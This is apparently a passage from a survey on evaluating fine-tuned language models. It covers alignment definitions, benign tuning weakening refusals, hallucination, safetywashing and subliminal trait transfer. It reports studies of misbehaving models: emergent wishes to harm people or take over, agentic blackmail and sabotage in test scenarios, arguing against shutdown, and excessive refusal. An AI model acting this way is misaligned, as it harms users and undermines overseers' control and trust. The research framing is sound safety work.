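A model with a 0.02 probability of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A model that fails every attempt before tuning and usually succeeds afterwards has probably gained more than a new style. Muennighoff and colleagues came close to this test by sampling 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and taking the most common one. The result was still worse than s1's, but this method would have missed a correct answer that appeared only a few times.

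The test has to make guessing difficult. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 100 random guesses would include the right one about 10 percent of the time. On a question with four options, ten random guesses would include it 94 percent of the time. The builder should therefore check the reasoning in any rare successes. Repeated failure doesn't prove inability either, because a model with a 0.5 percent chance of solving a problem would fail 100 times in a row 61 percent of the time.

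## Testing whether the model is better aligned

A model can become more skilled without behaving better. Papers on instruction data often describe their gains as better alignment, but they use "alignment" in several senses, and most of their benchmarks are relevant to only one or two of them.

### What "alignment" means in these papers

The survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) distinguishes between following instructions, matching people's preferences and acting on their values. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A stricter definition requires the model's aims to hold in situations unlike its training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model remains capable in a new situation but uses its abilities for something its developers didn't intend.

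Suppose a user asks for a five-star review of exactly 50 words for a kettle they have never owned. A model that writes a convincing review of that length follows the instruction and probably pleases the user, but it helps deceive other shoppers. Another model might decline in a chat, but its good conduct might not carry over to working as an agent for the kettle's maker, where it could still post such reviews.

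| Sense of alignment | Tests that bear on it |
| --- | --- |
| Following instructions | IFEval, IFBench |
| Matching preferences | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena |
| Being helpful, honest and harmless | Tests of refusal, truthfulness or bias, each covering a part |
| Having aims that hold in new situations | Scenarios unlike anything in the training data |

A higher IFEval or AlpacaEval score can count as better alignment in a narrow sense, but it doesn't show that the model is more honest or safer. Even a test described as measuring honesty may measure something else. SOS-Bench, for example, counts world knowledge as honesty. The usual instruction-tuning benchmarks also hardly test how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

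### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that ordinary instruction data can make a safe model less safe. They started with two models that already declined most harmful requests, and tuned them for one pass on Alpaca or on the pairs written by Databricks employees. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers with the worst rating:

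| Model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Databricks | After Databricks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Mixing in refusal examples undid only part of the damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell to 21.8 percent when 250 of them were added to Alpaca. With 1,000, it was 22.1 percent, still four times the original rate.

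These models are long out of date, but the problem remains. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data also makes safety test results less consistent, so a single run may be misleading. It also describes an earlier finding that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to reduce safety the most. If that holds generally, training on some of the formatting that judge models score higher may make a model less safe.

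One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) includes this explanation in its summary of the research. If this is right, a model that learns to open every reply with an answer could stop refusing harmful requests. It may still distinguish them from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can still tell the two apart using the model's internal activity.

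Fine-tuning a finished assistant, as s1 and OpenThoughts did, carries a greater risk of weakening refusals than fine-tuning a base model, which refuses few requests to begin with.

Fewer refusals can also be an improvement, if the model used to decline harmless questions. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and found that those best at refusing harmful requests tended to do worst on tests of excessive refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern across 134 models, with correlations of about −0.7. A builder needs both types of test, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on refusing harmful requests.

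### True facts can lead to false statements

Better datasets often contain more detailed answers, and some of the details will be new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how training on new facts affects the facts a model already has. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if none of 170 attempts gave the right answer. They then tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts. All the training answers were true.

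They summarized the results in an equation for accuracy on new questions:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a dataset of half known and half unknown facts, the predicted accuracy is about 40.6 percent (36.9 + 3.65) when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4 percent when it has learned everything. Unknown facts take longer to learn, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, accuracy was 37.5 percent with early stopping and 25.8 percent after 50 passes. Over the same period, accuracy on facts the model knew well before tuning fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

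This is probably because the model learns to give an answer whether or not it has any basis for one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0 percent right and 57.0 percent wrong. The new model answered 58.7 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, so over the whole test it got 36.3 percent right and 22.4 percent wrong. The new model would score lower on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, even though it gave less than half as many wrong answers.

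This result came from one model and one kind of short question, so the size of the effect in long answers is uncertain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a later finding that newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) taught Anthropic's Claude models about their intended character using either ordinary documents or chat answers with the same information. The documents led to better recall and less fabrication. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the chat format can also teach the assistant to make things up.

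Adding correct information to an answer therefore doesn't always improve it. The longer answer about Tanzania gives the decade of the government's decision, and training on it could do harm if the base model never learned that date.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety tests have the opposite problem: their scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They measured how closely safety tests follow capability in three steps:

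1. Put the scores of many models on many capability tests in a table, and rescale each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's value on it is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by the safety test, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

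Here is an invented example with five models and two capability tests:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.85 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −1.14 | 36 | 75 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 0 | 48 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 1.14 | 45 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 1.85 | 60 | 50 |

With two positively correlated tests, the first component always weights them equally. Model E is 1.50 standard deviations above the mean in maths and 1.12 above it in knowledge, so its capability score is (1.50 + 1.12) / √2 = 1.85. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the Spearman correlation is

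ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

On truthfulness, only C and D swap places, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On resisting flattery, they sum to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8.

Ren and colleagues used 12 capability tests and 26 chat models. These are some of their correlations, with higher scores always meaning safer conduct:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
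| --- | --- |
| ETHICS (recognizing everyday moral norms) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text adventures) | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. MT-Bench, which many papers use as evidence of alignment, therefore ranked these models much as a capability test would.

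A high correlation between capability and safety scores means that a developer could probably raise the safety score just by training a larger model. The safety property can still matter, and the correlation doesn't prove that capability causes it, since the developers of the strongest models may also do the most safety training. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives some support for this caution, finding that the correlations among models from the same organization varied in sign and averaged close to zero.

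The correlation also doesn't show what caused a particular gain after tuning on new data. If model C's truthfulness score rose from 48 to 56 after tuning while its maths and knowledge scores stayed the same, greater general capability would probably not be the cause. Papers should therefore report capability and safety scores together for the same pair of models. A test that returned random numbers would also have a low correlation, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good.

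Desai and colleagues repeated this type of analysis on 56 benchmarks and got similar results for models from before and after October 2024. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often agreed more with capability tests than with other tests meant to measure the same thing. Being scored by a judge model was also a better predictor that two benchmarks would rank models alike than covering the same subject. If a model gains on two judge-scored tests, one for helpfulness and one for safety, the same improvement may therefore be counted twice.

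### Traits that pass through filtered data

Builders usually screen synthetic data for harmful or unwanted content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model's traits can pass to a student through data with no visible trace of them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
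2. Discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one experiment with Qwen2.5 7B as both teacher and student, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. The effect almost vanished when Nief and colleagues tested the student without the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) they had used in training. It also depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

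Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model called Pythia. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than every untreated control, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Transfer is therefore far stronger when the models share a base model, but it can still occur when they don't.

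Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher had used each one. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained. The signal then lies in the statistics of the whole dataset, so a filter cannot detect it in any single sequence. Transfer also occurred in on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes no text to filter.

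*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues showed misaligned conduct can pass from teacher to student, as can harmless traits like a favourite animal. Text filters are still worth using against visible problems, but they can't show that data from a badly behaved teacher is safe, so a builder should also test how both teacher and student behave. Choosing a teacher may involve a trade-off, since Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that students often learn best from a teacher in their own model family, where traits should also pass most easily.

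### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one bad behavior can change its behavior in very different areas. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security flaws, expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world in answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from weakened refusals because the model produces harmful content even when the request is harmless.

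The best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20 percent, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because they gave interesting results. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a larger test with 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, so the comparison removed the general effect of tuning on code.

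They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds. The effect appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs they could stop training early enough to avoid it and keep at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. However, they counted a model as safe if it showed no statistically significant loss of alignment, so they could miss a small loss. One of the early-stopped models also behaved like the fully trained one when they gave it hostile prompts.

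Other 2026 studies also suggest limits to emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the effect weakens as a prompt's internal representation gets further from the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to surface features of the data. Models had seemed to recover quickly with a little good training, but most of this recovery disappeared when the team controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

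These experiments used datasets made up of insecure code, so they don't establish what the occasional careless program in an ordinary dataset would do. If it does cause a problem, the usual coding benchmarks wouldn't reveal it. HumanEval's test cases check whether a program works, so training on insecure code could raise the score.

### How far good conduct generalizes

Instruction tuning can also improve a model's behavior. Following instructions reliably is part of alignment, since an agent that ignores a request not to delete files is dangerous even if its answers sound kind. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers also became less toxic. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that training on good answers to some categories of harmful request improved safety in categories left out of the data, the opposite of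 emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train beneficial traits and also reports evidence that the improved behavior generalizes.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how far such training carries over. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios in which it could act as an agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then tuned it on different sets of good examples:

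| Training data | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

Demonstrations of the right action helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Answers that explained the reasons worked much better. The advice data did as well as the largest dataset, even though it had a small fraction of the text and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. This is unusually direct evidence that better answers to the same kind of prompt can improve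 a model's behavior, although the rewriting may also have changed the answers' length.

Training on scenarios close to the test also failed to improve results on a separate automated audit, even though it lowered the measured rate of misconduct. The advice data improved both. An alignment score, like an IFEval score, can therefore reflect practice for the test. Kutasov and colleagues tested their own company's models and acknowledge that their scenarios can't rule out misconduct in other situations.

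de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried the idea on a simpler habit. They trained Qwen3 4B to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then checked whether it did the same with other questions. With examples alone, it did so 10.3 percent of the time. When each training answer also stated the rule, the rate was 94.5 percent. But an irrelevant sentence in place of the rule still gave 62.5 percent, which they can't explain, so understanding the reason can't be the whole story. Explicit reasons also strengthened a bad trait, arguing against being shut down, so the method can spread whatever conduct the data contains.

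Their other experiments show two problems that a single alignment score would not reveal. Training on another model's reasoning lowered scores on GPQA, a science test, though mixing in the student model's own answers to ordinary questions recovered most of the loss. Later training on harmless data could also erase the good conduct without lowering the GPQA score. Developers should therefore repeat the tests of conduct after every later stage of training, even those meant only to improve maths or code.
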